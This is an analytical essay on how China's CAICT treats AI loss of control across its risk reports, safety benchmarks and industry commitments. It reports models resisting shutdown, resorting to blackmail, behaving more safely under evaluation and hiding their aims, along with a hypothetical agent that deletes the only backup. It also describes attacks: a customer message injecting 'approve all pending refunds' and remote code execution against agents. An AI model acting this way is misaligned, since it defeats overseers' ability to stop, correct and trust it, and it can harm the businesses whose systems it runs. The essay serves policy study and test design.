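| Downstream developers may increase software errors and loss of control | Brookings Institution | Reasons for industry to coordinate | A cause, but no case | Check suppliers and agree on responsibilities |
| "Loss of control or wrong decisions" may occur while a system runs | CAICT | Introduction to inherent risk | Neither | General testing and monitoring |
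| Misuse or unintended loss of control of frontier models may be catastrophic | Bletchley Declaration | International trends | Neither | None specific to it |
| Autonomy is a core risk of frontier models | UK AI Safety Institute | International trends | Neither | None specific to it |
| AI may have more freedom under reduced supervision | Interim scientific report | International trends | A contributing factor, but no case | None specific to it |

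The clearest explanation is in the point credited to Brookings, an American think tank. Downstream developers adjust another company's model and connect it to other software, so neither they nor that company fully understands the system.

For example, a shop might buy a chatbot and connect it to its refund system. The model's developer doesn't know that the chatbot can pay out money, and the shop doesn't know that the model sometimes follows instructions in customers' messages. A customer who writes "approve all pending refunds" could then trigger payments that neither company intended.

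This is a malfunction, and the shop can end it by disconnecting the refund system. For such problems, CAICT recommends that companies evaluate their suppliers, set out each side's responsibilities in contracts or technical standards, and regularly review third-party systems.

By "loss of control or wrong decisions" (失控或错误决策), CAICT almost certainly meant that a system malfunctions. CAICT doesn't define the phrase or give an example, but it writes that these inherent problems cause "operational risk" (操作性风险), while derived problems such as invasion of privacy and bias may lead to more harmful risks as AI spreads. CAICT would be unlikely to treat a permanent loss of human power over machines as less harmful than a breach of privacy.

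CAICT shortened the Bletchley Declaration in a way that changed its meaning. The declaration linked unintended "issues of control" to a model's alignment with human intent. CAICT wrote 意外失控 ("unintended loss of control") and left out alignment. The Chinese is more alarming than the original, because "issues of control" can be small and temporary. Without the mention of alignment, readers also don't learn that the problem is a model doing something other than what people intended.

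CAICT cited the declaration and the UK institute's work to show that governments and international bodies were paying more attention to future risks. It also made its own claim that AI's potential risks are hard to predict and that AI's abilities may exceed current understanding. This uncertainty is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but CAICT did not say it expected people to lose control of AI.

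CAICT borrowed the interim scientific report's section on factors that increase many risks at once, including unreliable systems, opaque models and AI that acts more freely with less supervision. CAICT left out the report's account of loss of control as a risk in its own right.

CAICT did much the same with an article in *Science*. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) warns in its abstract of widespread damage to society, deliberate misuse and an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI. CAICT's summary mentions social injustice, instability, automated warfare and crime, but not the loss of human control. Its footnote links to a Tencent news page, whose writer may have left the warning out first.

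The word 对齐 (alignment) does not appear in the report's running text, although CAICT's blue paper had presented value alignment as an important remedy 13 months earlier. CAICT still recommends some of the methods under other names, advising companies to clean their training data, fine-tune models to improve their defences, and filter prompts and answers. It also describes CValues, a set of test questions that experts wrote for an Alibaba project on the safety of Chinese language models. But unlike in the blue paper, CAICT does not ask how to keep a system in line with human values over the long term.

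### A company routine without a test for loss of control

CAICT's three-step routine for companies is to identify, assess and respond to risks. None of the steps includes a test of whether people can keep control of a system.

CAICT recommends identifying risks with a "red team" and a "blue team", which both prepare for a human opponent. The red team plays the attacker, searching the code for vulnerabilities and trying to trick the model into bad answers. The blue team defends the system and looks for poisoned training data.

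CAICT also wants companies to monitor their computing resources for malicious use. Such monitoring could reveal an AI agent that has taken over more servers than its task needs, but CAICT presents it as a way to protect hardware and computing power. For derived risks, CAICT offers only one sentence on studying each level, detecting unusual behaviour and reviewing development and use. That sentence gives no specific test for loss of control, but it gives none for weapons knowledge or energy use either.

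In the assessment step, a company estimates how likely each risk is and how much damage it would cause. For example, if the company estimates a 10% chance of a data leak that would cost 20 million yuan, the expected loss is 0.10 × 20 million = 2 million yuan.

For loss of control, the company has no past cases from which to estimate the likelihood. It might guess one in a million and count only its own value, 1 billion yuan, as the possible loss. The expected loss is then 1,000 yuan, which puts the risk at the bottom of the list. CAICT tells companies to include harm to social order and ethics, and suggests simulations, but it doesn't explain how to put a monetary value on a catastrophe that has never happened.

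CAICT advises companies to delay or cancel deployment when they cannot quickly reduce a high-priority risk with a large impact. This advice is weaker than the Seoul summit commitments that CAICT describes, in which 16 AI companies promised to set risk thresholds and to pause both development and deployment if the risk became too great. Pausing development matters because a model that can copy itself might do so in the laboratory, before deployment.

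CAICT's 2020 AI Security Framework offered companies more on this point, describing circuit breakers and stop buttons. The 2024 report presents human supervision as a principle to adopt only where it describes the OECD's AI principles. CAICT asks technology providers to make their systems highly controllable (可控性) but does not say what they should measure.

### Would a guide for companies include it?

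The report's subtitle describes a practical plan for industry, and such a guide would naturally stress risks that companies can manage now. CAICT tells companies that their resources are limited and that removing every risk is neither worthwhile nor technically possible. A hospital buying a chatbot has little need for guidance on AI that copies itself. Experts also broadly agreed that existing systems could not escape human control, as Bengio and his co-authors reported a month later.

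This is a better explanation for the missing test than for the missing category. The classification includes carbon emissions, national employment and nuclear weapons, which a hospital cannot manage either. CAICT also addresses technology providers, some of which build large models and could test whether those models obey a stop command.

CAICT wrote the report for the government as well as companies. In its closing recommendations, it asks the government to create standards for grading risks, from inherent to derived, and a national database of AI risks. The recommendations don't mention loss of control, although governments would be better placed than most companies to prepare for it.

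Other Chinese guidance aimed mainly at companies did include this risk. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes Framework 1.0 as applying mainly to the private sector. TC260's framework included the risk that AI could one day compete with humanity for control, though its countermeasures were weak. CAICT probably saw loss of control in this larger sense as an international concern worth reporting, but not yet as a risk to include in its own classification.

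### The AI Development Report of the same month

Also in December 2024, CAICT published *人工智能发展报告(2024 年)* (2024) ("AI Development Report"), a broader survey of AI technology and industry. Its safety chapter uses almost the same division, with "own security" (自身安全) in place of inherent security and the same three levels of derived risk.

The AI Risk Governance Report places loss of control (失控) under derived risk. CAICT writes that individuals and organisations suffer when people misuse the technology or it goes out of control (技术被滥用或失控后). Its example is a series of frauds in which criminals imitated people's faces and voices. The software did what the criminals wanted, so the example illustrates misuse but does not explain loss of control. In another report that month, CAICT used the same word for an inherent problem.

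The AI Development Report uses the phrase "unsustainable and uncontrollable risks" (不可持续、不可控的风险) for risks at the level of humanity. "Unsustainable" refers to energy use, such as the 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity used to train GPT-3. "Uncontrollable" refers to extreme risks that future frontier models might create in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not to machines escaping human control. CAICT then cites the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who warned of serious unintended consequences from AI's rapid development. Those consequences could include a loss of human control, but CAICT does not draw that conclusion.

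The AI Development Report also covers some matters that the AI Risk Governance Report omits. It lists risks to life and military risks, citing Israel's use of AI to strike more than 11,000 targets in Gaza as an example. CAICT had therefore not dropped these concerns. The AI Development Report also names TC260's Framework 1.0 among China's governance measures, so at least some CAICT staff knew of the framework when the AI Risk Governance Report left it out.

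The AI Development Report uses 对齐 (alignment) only for matching the features of images and text so that a model can process them together, or for adjusting a model to reduce hallucination. CAICT does not use the term there to mean that a system shares people's goals.

Besides these two reports, CAICT wrote an AI Governance Blue Book (人工智能治理蓝皮书) in 2024, which it cites in the preface to its report dated 2025. A later CAICT survey of the industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, has a figure on how present risks and frontier risks (前沿风险) arise together. Neither of the December 2024 reports divides risk into present and frontier risks.

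CAICT was already enthusiastic about AI agents. Its AI Development Report describes large models as having "a brain but no hands" (有脑无手), a problem that agents solve by using tools and searching databases. It reports that GPT-3.5 solved 48% of the problems in a coding test and GPT-4 solved 67%, but that GPT-3.5 overtook GPT-4 when working through the problems in steps as an agent. CAICT also expected AI to gain more uses because agents can optimise themselves. But the report's safety chapter doesn't discuss agents using their tools against people's wishes. The AI Risk Governance Report mentions agents only as one of the innovations that safety governance was struggling to keep up with.

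## The 2025 report: agents and models that may not stay under control

In its 2025 report, published in January 2026, CAICT itself warned of loss of control. Thirteen months earlier, it had mostly repeated other people's warnings. The 2025 report said that large models bring "systemic problems" beyond ordinary security holes: models misjudge when they make decisions autonomously, value alignment fails (价值对齐失效), and the technology may even go out of control (技术失控).

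The word 失控 (loss of control) appears nowhere else in the report. CAICT had used it three times in the AI Risk Governance Report of 2024, but the concern had not faded since then. CAICT doesn't define "technology out of control". It uses the phrase to argue that companies can no longer rely on fixed standards or on repairs after something has gone wrong, because nobody knows the limits of a model's abilities and those limits keep changing. CAICT probably meant something more serious than an ordinary malfunction, since a company can repair a fault once it has found it. However, CAICT did not write that people might lose the power to stop a system.

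CAICT also acknowledged that its analysis covered only existing technology and risks that had already appeared, and it called for a view of AI safety that changes as the technology does.

### What changed in the list of risks

CAICT kept its division between inherent risk, which comes from the system, and derived risk, which comes from its use, but the contents of both groups changed a good deal. taibo.cn's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026) translates CAICT's term for inherent risk as "endogenous safety".

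| Group | AI Risk Governance Report, 2024 | Report dated 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Data; algorithms and models; software and infrastructure | Opaque models and polluted data; problems that grow with a model's abilities; attacks that are easier than defence |
| Derived risk, by product | None | Agents; misuse of open-source models; flaws in software tools |
| Derived risk, by who suffers | Individuals and organisations; state and society; humanity | Individuals; groups; society |
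| Management and cooperation | Outside the classification | Two further groups of "challenges" for companies and the industry |

In 2023 CAICT listed uncontrollable new abilities among technical defects. In 2024 it arranged inherent risk by component, so that a company could check its data, model and software in turn. The 2025 list has a heading on how models' growing abilities "induce problems of safety and control" (诱发安全可控难题).

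Software flaws moved the other way, from inherent to derived risk. CAICT's example is Ollama, a program for running models on your own machines. By default, it left a network port open without requiring a password, so a stranger could extract data or shut down the service. In 2024, CAICT had classed similar flaws in LocalAI as inherent risk. CAICT doesn't explain the change, but it leaves the inherent risk category more focused on the model itself.

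The 2025 report no longer has a level for risks to humanity, which had included weapons of mass destruction. It mentions biological and chemical weapons in a passage on management, where it concedes that companies can hardly calculate how likely such misuse is. The routine CAICT recommended in 2024 had the same difficulty with calculating likelihood.

CAICT therefore removed its highest level of harm just as it began to warn of loss of control in its own name. The two changes are compatible because it classified uncontrollable behaviour by its cause, the model, rather than by who is harmed. But this also meant that CAICT never had to say how bad the result could be. The same category would include both a chatbot that ignores an order to stop and a system that nobody can ever stop.

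### Uncontrollable behaviour as an effect of new abilities

CAICT repeated the argument of its 2023 blue paper that unpredictable new abilities can make a model's behaviour uncontrollable (行为不可控). It wrote that such abilities appear once a model reaches tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It also wrote that training cannot set precise limits on these abilities.

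The blue paper's only example had been a threatening message from ChatGPT. The new report has better evidence, all of it from other organisations:

- **Refusal to shut down.** Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests.
- **Blackmail.** Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one safety test.
- **Different behaviour under testing.** The paper *Evaluation Faking* reported that some models with strong reasoning or memory behaved more safely in tests than in real use.

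These findings concern human control in the ordinary sense, and the first two include counts that other researchers can try to reproduce. But the counts depend heavily on the test conditions. Yao Xu and colleagues cite 79% for an OpenAI model, far above the 7% that CAICT chose to cite for o3.

The findings don't establish CAICT's explanation that refusal to shut down is an emergent ability. To show that, researchers would have to compare small and large models and find that the behaviour appears only above some size. *Evaluation Faking* comes closest, because CAICT links its result to reasoning models with 32 billion to 671 billion parameters. But reasoning ability or memory could cause the behaviour even if size did not.

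Whether these results count as loss of control depends on the definition. They meet the broad definition that Li Qiang proposed in the Tsinghua glossary, since the models did not behave as people intended. The narrower definition in the International AI Safety Report requires that people have no clear way to regain control, and the results don't meet it because the testers could end their tests. "Uncontrollable" is therefore too strong a word for what the experiments found, though the results are a good reason to worry about more capable models.

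CAICT sourced some claims more carefully than others. It cites Palisade's own account of the shutdown tests but an education technology news site for the blackmail result. It gives no separate source for its claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 hid their aims in extreme situations and tried to evade evaluation. Right after these findings, it mentions an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, which it describes as a warning of huge potential risks. The statement shows that scientists were worried but is not evidence about any existing model.

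All the models that CAICT names in this passage are American. *Evaluation Faking* probably included at least one Chinese model, because 671 billion parameters is the size of DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model, but CAICT doesn't name it. The slide version of the report does include a Chinese model. According to ChinAI, it describes a February 2025 chess game in which DeepSeek persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made illegal moves and won. The full report leaves out the game, which as a single case would have been weak evidence of a general tendency to deceive.

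CAICT had only tests as evidence for loss of control, but for some derived risks it cites lawsuits by people who complained of real losses. In one, American parents blamed ChatGPT for their 16-year-old son's suicide. Another accuses the software company Workday's recruitment tool of rejecting older applicants. The lawsuits don't prove that the software caused the harm.

### Hallucination, which CAICT measured itself

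The same heading on safety and control also covers hallucination. CAICT's AI research institute found false or unfaithful output in more than 10% of answers from language models and more than 30% of answers from multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. ChinAI, citing the slides, reports that CAICT tested fifteen models and that all of them exceeded 10%, though their rates varied widely.

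CAICT distinguishes between factual hallucinations, which contradict the real world, and unfaithful ones, which contradict what the user supplied. Testers find factual hallucinations by comparing the answer with a reliable source. If a contract sets a 5% penalty for late delivery and a model summarises it as 8%, that is an unfaithful hallucination. Giving the wrong year for the law on which the contract rests would be a factual one.

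CAICT describes hallucination as a side effect of creativity. Models that get better at mathematics or programming often become less accurate about facts. This explanation is plausible, but the two overall rates can't confirm it. CAICT would have to show that more creative models also make more errors.

The rates are also hard to apply to everyday use, because the report doesn't describe the questions behind them, and testers often choose questions that models tend to get wrong. At a 10% rate, a hospital assistant that answered 500 questions a day would give 50 answers containing a hallucination, which staff would have to catch. The hospital's own rate could be much lower, or higher if its questions are about rare diseases.

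Even so, a developer can use this kind of measurement by changing the model, repeating the test and seeing whether the rate falls. The report contains no such figure from CAICT itself for refusal to shut down or for deception. CAICT's own testing supports a claim about accuracy, but its strongest claim about control depends on other people's experiments.

Putting the two under one heading also preserves an old ambiguity. "Controllable" (可控) can describe a model that gets its facts right or one that stops when told to. A company could halve its model's hallucination rate and truthfully report progress on "safety and control" without having tested whether anyone can stop the model.

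### Agents as software with permissions

An AI agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts. CAICT describes the change from chatbots to agents as a shift from "language generator" to "task executor". It classifies agents under derived risk, separately from the models that refused to shut down, and writes about them mainly as software that attackers can exploit.

The report's central example is remote code execution, in which an attacker makes someone else's computer run the attacker's commands. According to CAICT, some frameworks for building agents trust any request that seems to come from the same machine and don't check who sent it. An attacker who exploits this can use any tools the agent has, such as those for reading the owner's email or making payments.

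To address these risks, CAICT wants companies to limit what each agent may do and to verify its identity. It cites OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which has a "watch mode" that pauses certain sensitive tasks when the user leaves, and which asks permission before important actions that affect the outside world. CAICT says companies should also assess the rights of others whom an agent affects, including the users whose data it collects and the makers of the apps it operates. This last concern is a practical one, since in February 2026 so many people asked Alibaba's Qwen to order milk tea for them that its servers crashed, according to the Global Times. The same article quotes Wu Tongning, deputy head of CAICT's AI research institute, on agents as the step from talking to doing.

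Some agent failures fit neither of CAICT's two headings because they involve neither a security hole nor a refusal to shut down. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce storage costs, and the agent deletes the only backup of the company's accounts. No attacker took part, the agent had permission to delete files, and it would have stopped if anyone had told it to. A request for confirmation might have prevented the deletion, but only if the person asked understood which files the agent meant.

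#### Agents in CAICT's other publications

CAICT usually writes about agents as an opportunity, as in its AI Development Report of December 2024. A year later, in a report with Peking University, it defined government-service agents as AI systems in public administration that perceive their surroundings, decide independently, call tools and carry out tasks. In January 2026, the month of the risk report, CAICT welcomed the move towards "autonomous decision-making and execution" in its industry report and described AI as changing from a tool into a "symbiotic partner". CAICT presents independence as an advantage in these publications, while the risk report treats misjudgement by models that decide for themselves as a systemic problem.

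A few months later, CAICT's industry alliance published the most detailed treatment of agent risk, a guide to deploying agents like OpenClaw (AIIA, 2026). OpenClaw is an open-source program that can run commands, open files and control a browser on its owner's computer. CAICT is listed first among the guide's drafting organisations, which include Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The guide divides the risks into nine groups. Six are technical and correspond to parts of the software that can fail, from the channels that receive messages to the logs that should record what happened. The other three are legal compliance, maintenance and staff.

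AIIA uses 失控 ("loss of control") in two of the technical groups. In "node loss of control" (节点失控), an attacker takes over a machine connected to the agent and uses it to reach the company's internal network. The glossary defines "cascading loss of control" (级联失控) as abnormal behaviour that starts from one compromised part and grows step by step through other agents or systems. This definition is an improvement on the risk reports of 2024 and 2025, which don't define loss of control at all, but it covers only the cascading kind.

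Cascades worry security specialists because a false instruction can spread quickly from one agent to many. If a compromised agent passes the instruction to three others, and each agent that receives it passes it to three more, it reaches 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 agents after three steps. Those 39 agents may all be working as designed, since they are designed to trust other agents.

The guide also describes a problem similar to that of the deleted backup. Under "intent deviation" (意图偏离), AIIA points out that what a user says, what the model understands and what the tools do may not match. The danger is greatest for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or transferring money. This is misalignment on a small scale, although AIIA does not use that term. AIIA recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and asking a person to confirm risky actions.

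For emergencies, AIIA wants an administrator who can stop the agent, disable its passwords and keys, and isolate the machines it uses. These steps give people more power over a system than anything CAICT recommended to companies in 2024. Disabling the keys and isolating the machines could work even if the model ignored an order to stop, because these steps act on the systems around it. They would fail if the agent had obtained other keys or copied itself to a machine the administrator didn't know about, a possibility AIIA does not discuss.

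In June 2026, CAICT and the security company 360 published a report on agents for businesses. They recommend that a system automatically block risky operations and call in a person, and do the same when a task exceeds the agent's abilities. They propose a maximum number of steps for each task, so that an agent can't loop indefinitely. The report brings back circuit breakers, which CAICT had described in 2020 and left out in 2024. It lists value alignment among additional tests, next to audits of the software supply chain, but doesn't explain how to test it.

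These publications add detail to CAICT's general classification but do not revise it. They divide agent risks by which part of the software fails or which management task a company neglects. The last two general risk reports came out in December 2024 and January 2026, so if CAICT keeps that pace, a new list would be due around the end of 2026.

### Two senses of alignment

CAICT uses both the broad and the narrow sense of alignment without distinguishing them. The report uses "value alignment lapses" in the broad sense near the start. Its advice to developers uses "safety alignment" (安全对齐) in the narrow sense of training models to give safe answers. CAICT recommends safety alignment during the original training and afterwards, when a company can adjust an existing model with a small set of well-chosen questions and answers.

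It names three methods, which engineers often combine:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** shows the model good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe. Training makes the safe one more likely relative to the other.
3. **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** has the model write several answers, scores each one and compares it with the group's average.

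As an example of the third, suppose a user asks for a false story about a bank's collapse. The model writes four answers, and a separate scoring model gives them 9, 7, 2 and 2 points out of 10. The average is (9 + 7 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 5. Training then makes answers like the first two, which scored above the average, more likely and answers like the last two less likely. After many rounds, the model will usually decline to write the story.

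CAICT hopes that early training will teach a model the real difference between safety and danger, beyond "surface rules". The scores can't show whether this has happened, because a model that has only learned which phrases score well may earn the same 9 points as one that has learned why false stories about banks are harmful. The two models will differ only in situations that the training did not cover.

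Agents often meet such situations. A bank could train a model on 5,000 safe answers about fraud and then connect it to customers' accounts. None of those answers required the model to decide whether to move someone's money. It might explain the rules against fraud perfectly and still make an improper transfer because it misunderstood its task, so the bank also needs to know how the model acts when it has access to accounts.

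A second difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Two models might each give 990 safe answers to 1,000 test questions, even though one behaves the same way everywhere and the other is careful only during tests. More questions of the same kind would not tell them apart. *Evaluation Faking* provides evidence of this problem, and CAICT describes the result as a deliberate increase in "safety alignment" during tests. On that account, a model's success at the narrow kind of alignment can hide its failure at the broad kind.

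The safe answers may also reflect legal requirements rather than human interests in general. Chinese rules, for example, require models to avoid content that incites subversion, so developers in China have to train models to do that as well as to refuse to help with fraud. A model can follow such rules closely and still pursue a harmful goal as an agent, while a research model with few restrictions on its answers may carry out its user's tasks faithfully.

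Safety training is still useful because it makes models less helpful to criminals and less likely to frighten or mislead ordinary users, and these are the problems most companies face today. But a high safety score is not evidence that a model shares people's goals.

CAICT partly recognises the difficulty. It wants tests for models that comply on the surface and break the rules in substance (表面合规、实质违规), and cites work by Anthropic, Apollo Research, OpenAI and others. It says companies should "carry out" attacks on their own models and "implement" tests for hallucination, but "explore" tests of autonomy, which suggests that it thinks autonomy testing is less developed. All its examples of autonomy tests come from abroad.

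### Near-term priorities and a distant prospect

For the short and medium term, CAICT sets four priorities:

- **Content:** hidden marks that are hard to remove, so that people can trace AI-generated material to its source.
- **Transparency:** explanations of the factors behind a decision in fields such as medicine, finance and driving.
- **Management:** a repeating cycle in which companies plan, act, check and correct.
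- **Testing:** separate safety standards and tests for each industry.

None of the four is specifically about people's ability to stop a system. They could help indirectly, since an industry's standards might include a stop test and an explanation might reveal that a model is pursuing the wrong goal. Some industries already deal with control in practical ways. Financial firms, for instance, are exploring a four-level scale of how independently a model acts, which they combine with the risk of the task. Drafting an advertisement and approving a loan would then call for different safeguards even if the same model did both.

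Only the last paragraph of the report discusses the distant future. CAICT expects AI to develop from a tool into an actor that adapts and changes its own strategy. It says AI may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and that it remains hugely uncertain whether AI's behaviour will then agree with "core human interests". This is the alignment problem in the broad sense, though CAICT doesn't use the word 对齐 (alignment) here. The paragraph is also the report's clearest statement that AI could come to act fundamentally against people's interests.

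CAICT placed this danger in the "distant future" (远期未来), but earlier in the same report it cited models that already refuse to shut down and behave differently in tests. It described no intermediate stage and no signs that companies or governments could use to tell whether the danger was getting closer. One possible sign is a rise, from one generation of models to the next, in how often they refuse to shut down, which CAICT could measure as it does hallucination.

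CAICT probably did not copy the scenario from TC260's Framework 2.0, published four months earlier. The framework describes an AI that becomes self-aware after acquiring resources and copying itself, while CAICT's paragraph mentions self-awareness but not acquiring resources or self-copying. CAICT's survey of Chinese policy doesn't name the framework either, although it does describe a standards plan from a committee of CAICT's own ministry. At least the remedy probably came from an international source. CAICT prints "Safety by design" in English in the middle of a Chinese sentence, and the Shanghai statement, which CAICT cites elsewhere, had called for research on the same idea.

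CAICT justifies its practical emphasis by arguing that global attention has moved from broad risks to the concrete ones that arise as industry develops (从对于宏观风险的关注具象化至产业发展中的安全风险). Its examples include the "action" summit in Paris and the renaming of the British AI Safety Institute, both of which Yao Xu and colleagues also cite. The EU had also proposed delaying parts of its AI law, and the American government was cutting regulation.

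These examples show a change among Western governments, and even there names are a rough guide, since an institute can change its name and continue much of its work. CAICT's own survey also includes evidence on the other side, reporting that in July 2025 scientists in Shanghai called for red lines and that in December New York adopted a law on the most advanced models.

Later work makes the claim look even weaker as it applies to researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. CAICT had cited the 2025 edition in its account of Singapore's approach to regulation. Interest also continued in China, where the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) and a Fudan University institute released a report devoted to superintelligence that same month, according to CGAIG's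 *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (2026).

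## From categories to tests and company commitments

CAICT was testing AI models and collecting safety promises from companies well before January 2026, when it warned of loss of control in its own name. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and released the AI Safety Commitments that December, both through AIIA, its industry alliance. The warning therefore didn't prompt either of them, but CAICT has revised both since their launch and could have added tests or duties on human control.

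### The AI Safety Benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to many models to compare them. In the simplest kind, a tester asks for something the model should refuse, such as help forging an identity card, and a person or another program marks the answer as safe or unsafe.

CAICT said in December 2024 that the first version had more than 500,000 test inputs on content security, covering "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线), information leaks, and social ethics. A second part tested resistance to attack, with more than 80 templates for disguising a forbidden request and dozens of methods that combine images with text.

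In its report dated 2025, CAICT writes that the benchmark helps companies keep to the bottom lines and red lines of compliance (合规底线与红线), meaning the limits Chinese rules set on content. These "red lines" are different from the limits on AI behaviour that scientists proposed in Beijing in March 2024.

The first round touched on loss of control. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a review of three Chinese safety benchmarks, lists "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" among the round's topics. If CAICT tested these with ordinary questions, the answers show how models talk about power, which is poor evidence of how they would act as agents.

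By January 2026 the benchmark had more than a million test items covering over 30 types of risk and more than 20 methods of attack, and over 30 organisations had joined the work. The three broad groups were nearly the same as before, with data security replacing information leaks. CAICT doesn't explain how it counts test items, so the doubling in size may exaggerate the growth. If it pairs every question with every attack, 50,000 questions and 20 attacks would make a million items.

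CAICT published new results every quarter, which made its benchmark the "clear standout" of the three that ChinAI reviewed. In the last quarter of 2024, it tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against various attacks. It did not publish which scores belonged to which companies, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer product. The results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, and Jeffrey Ding concluded that the benchmark's scope was shrinking. He withdrew that conclusion in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, because he had missed a set of detailed tests on models that write code.

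### What CAICT found in coding models

CAICT released the coding results in July 2025. It had tested 15 open-source models, nine of them from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", apparently the lowest grade. "Controllable" here seems to mean a risk small enough to manage, which is close to CAICT's loosest use of the word in 2018.

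Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports the numbers behind the grades. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

These are CAICT's most useful safety results because they measure a serious danger and lead to a grade. But the danger they measure is misuse, so a developer could fix every problem the test finds without learning whether the model would stop when told to.

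CAICT did report one case of a model failing to stop. According to ChinAI, researchers at Peking University found that certain harmless questions sent DeepSeek's R1 model into a chain of reasoning that it could not end. R1 was out of control in the everyday sense, but its operator could cut it off with a time limit, so the failure is much closer to a frozen computer than to a machine that resists its owner.

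### The frontier dimension of version 2.0

In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark as version 2.0, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenario and frontier (前沿). The text of CAICT's report refers readers to a diagram and doesn't define the dimensions. "Protection" probably means resistance to attack, and "scenario" probably means particular industries such as medicine.

"Frontier" is harder to interpret. It could mean autonomy, deception or knowledge that helps people build weapons, as it often does in international discussions. It could also mean new kinds of product, since AIIA's 2024 commitments call agents and robots "frontier applications". On the second reading, a test of whether a household robot respects privacy would fall under "frontier".

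According to Concordia AI, a CAICT report published on 24 November 2025 made "frontier risks" a separate category at the model level and divided them into "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. This classification is clearer than the one in CAICT's report dated 2025 but published in January 2026, which has no heading for frontier risks. The evidence for self-awareness was weak. CAICT cited a case in which AI agents conversed in a non-human language, but computers routinely exchange data in forms people cannot read, and this isn't generally considered a sign of awareness.

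The frontier dimension may therefore cover alignment or autonomy. It is less likely to cover dangerous knowledge, because the November report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Concordia AI found this surprising, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. But a heading in a framework doesn't prove that CAICT has run a test under it, and CAICT's published results up to early 2026 mostly concern content, attacks, hallucination and code.

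CAICT's priorities help explain this. In November it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as medium priority, because they do limited harm but happen often. It rated loss of control over general AI as "medium-low", because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely to happen soon. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for that risk.

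This ranking is defensible for an institute with limited staff, but CAICT needs tests to know whether loss of control is still unlikely. If it waits to measure this risk until the risk seems probable, it will have no earlier figures to compare with. Long-term monitoring would require repeating some test on each new generation of models, which need not be expensive.

In the November report, CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. In January it listed its own benchmark under content security and gave only foreign examples of tests for dangerous levels of ability, including the work of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The Chinese emphasis also appears in *Chinese SafetyQA*, a benchmark that CAICT staff wrote with Alibaba,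 in which Tan, Zheng and colleagues treat a model's safety as closely linked to how well it understands law, policy and ethics.

CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI lists five categories that differ from those of version 2.0: the safety of models, development platforms, applications and infrastructure, and the use of AI as a security tool. Of the tests Ding picked out, the closest to autonomy is an "AI coding autonomy rate", whose name suggests that it measures how much programming an AI does without help. If so, it would not show whether the AI stops when told to.

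A certificate implies some kind of pass mark, but the announcement gave few details, and CAICT had kept most earlier results anonymous. It remains unclear whether the summer's tests covered human control, or whether a company that did badly would face any consequence beyond not receiving a certificate.

### What a test of human control would measure

For most content tests, one question and one answer are enough. To test control, the tester has to let an agent carry out a whole task with real tools in a closed environment and record what it does. At least four things matter:

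- **Stopping:** whether the agent stops or hands over when a person tells it to, including halfway through a task.
- **Limits:** whether it keeps to the permissions and computing resources it received.
- **Honesty:** whether it reports its actions truthfully, and behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.
- **Supervision:** whether the people in charge notice a problem and can act in time.

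The last item concerns people more than the model, since even an agent that follows instructions can act too fast for anyone to intervene. Model benchmarks alone therefore cannot cover it. This may be one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk separately from the evaluation of systems.

A tester would also want to measure what a model can do, even if it has never misbehaved. A model that can work unsupervised for only a few minutes poses little danger whatever its tendencies, but an occasional refusal to stop becomes much more serious once a model can work alone for days.

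Then someone has to set a limit and run enough trials to check it. Suppose an agent may ignore a stop command no more than once in 1,000 trials, and a company runs 1,000 trials without a failure. The agent could still be over the limit. If its true failure rate were 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, it would have about a 14% chance (0.998^1000) of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. With 3,000 trials, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The trials also have to resemble the agent's real work, and questions about forbidden content, however many the company asks, don't test whether the agent obeys a stop command.

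### Six promises and a rewritten one

CAICT's other instrument is a set of promises. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six of them. Signatories promise to:

1. appoint a safety team and a responsible leader, set "risk baselines" and manage risk throughout development and deployment;
2. test models before they release or update them, with specialists who play the attacker;
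3. protect training data and users' data;
4. test and monitor their hardware and software, and prepare for incidents;
5. tell the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it carries;
6. carry out frontier safety research.

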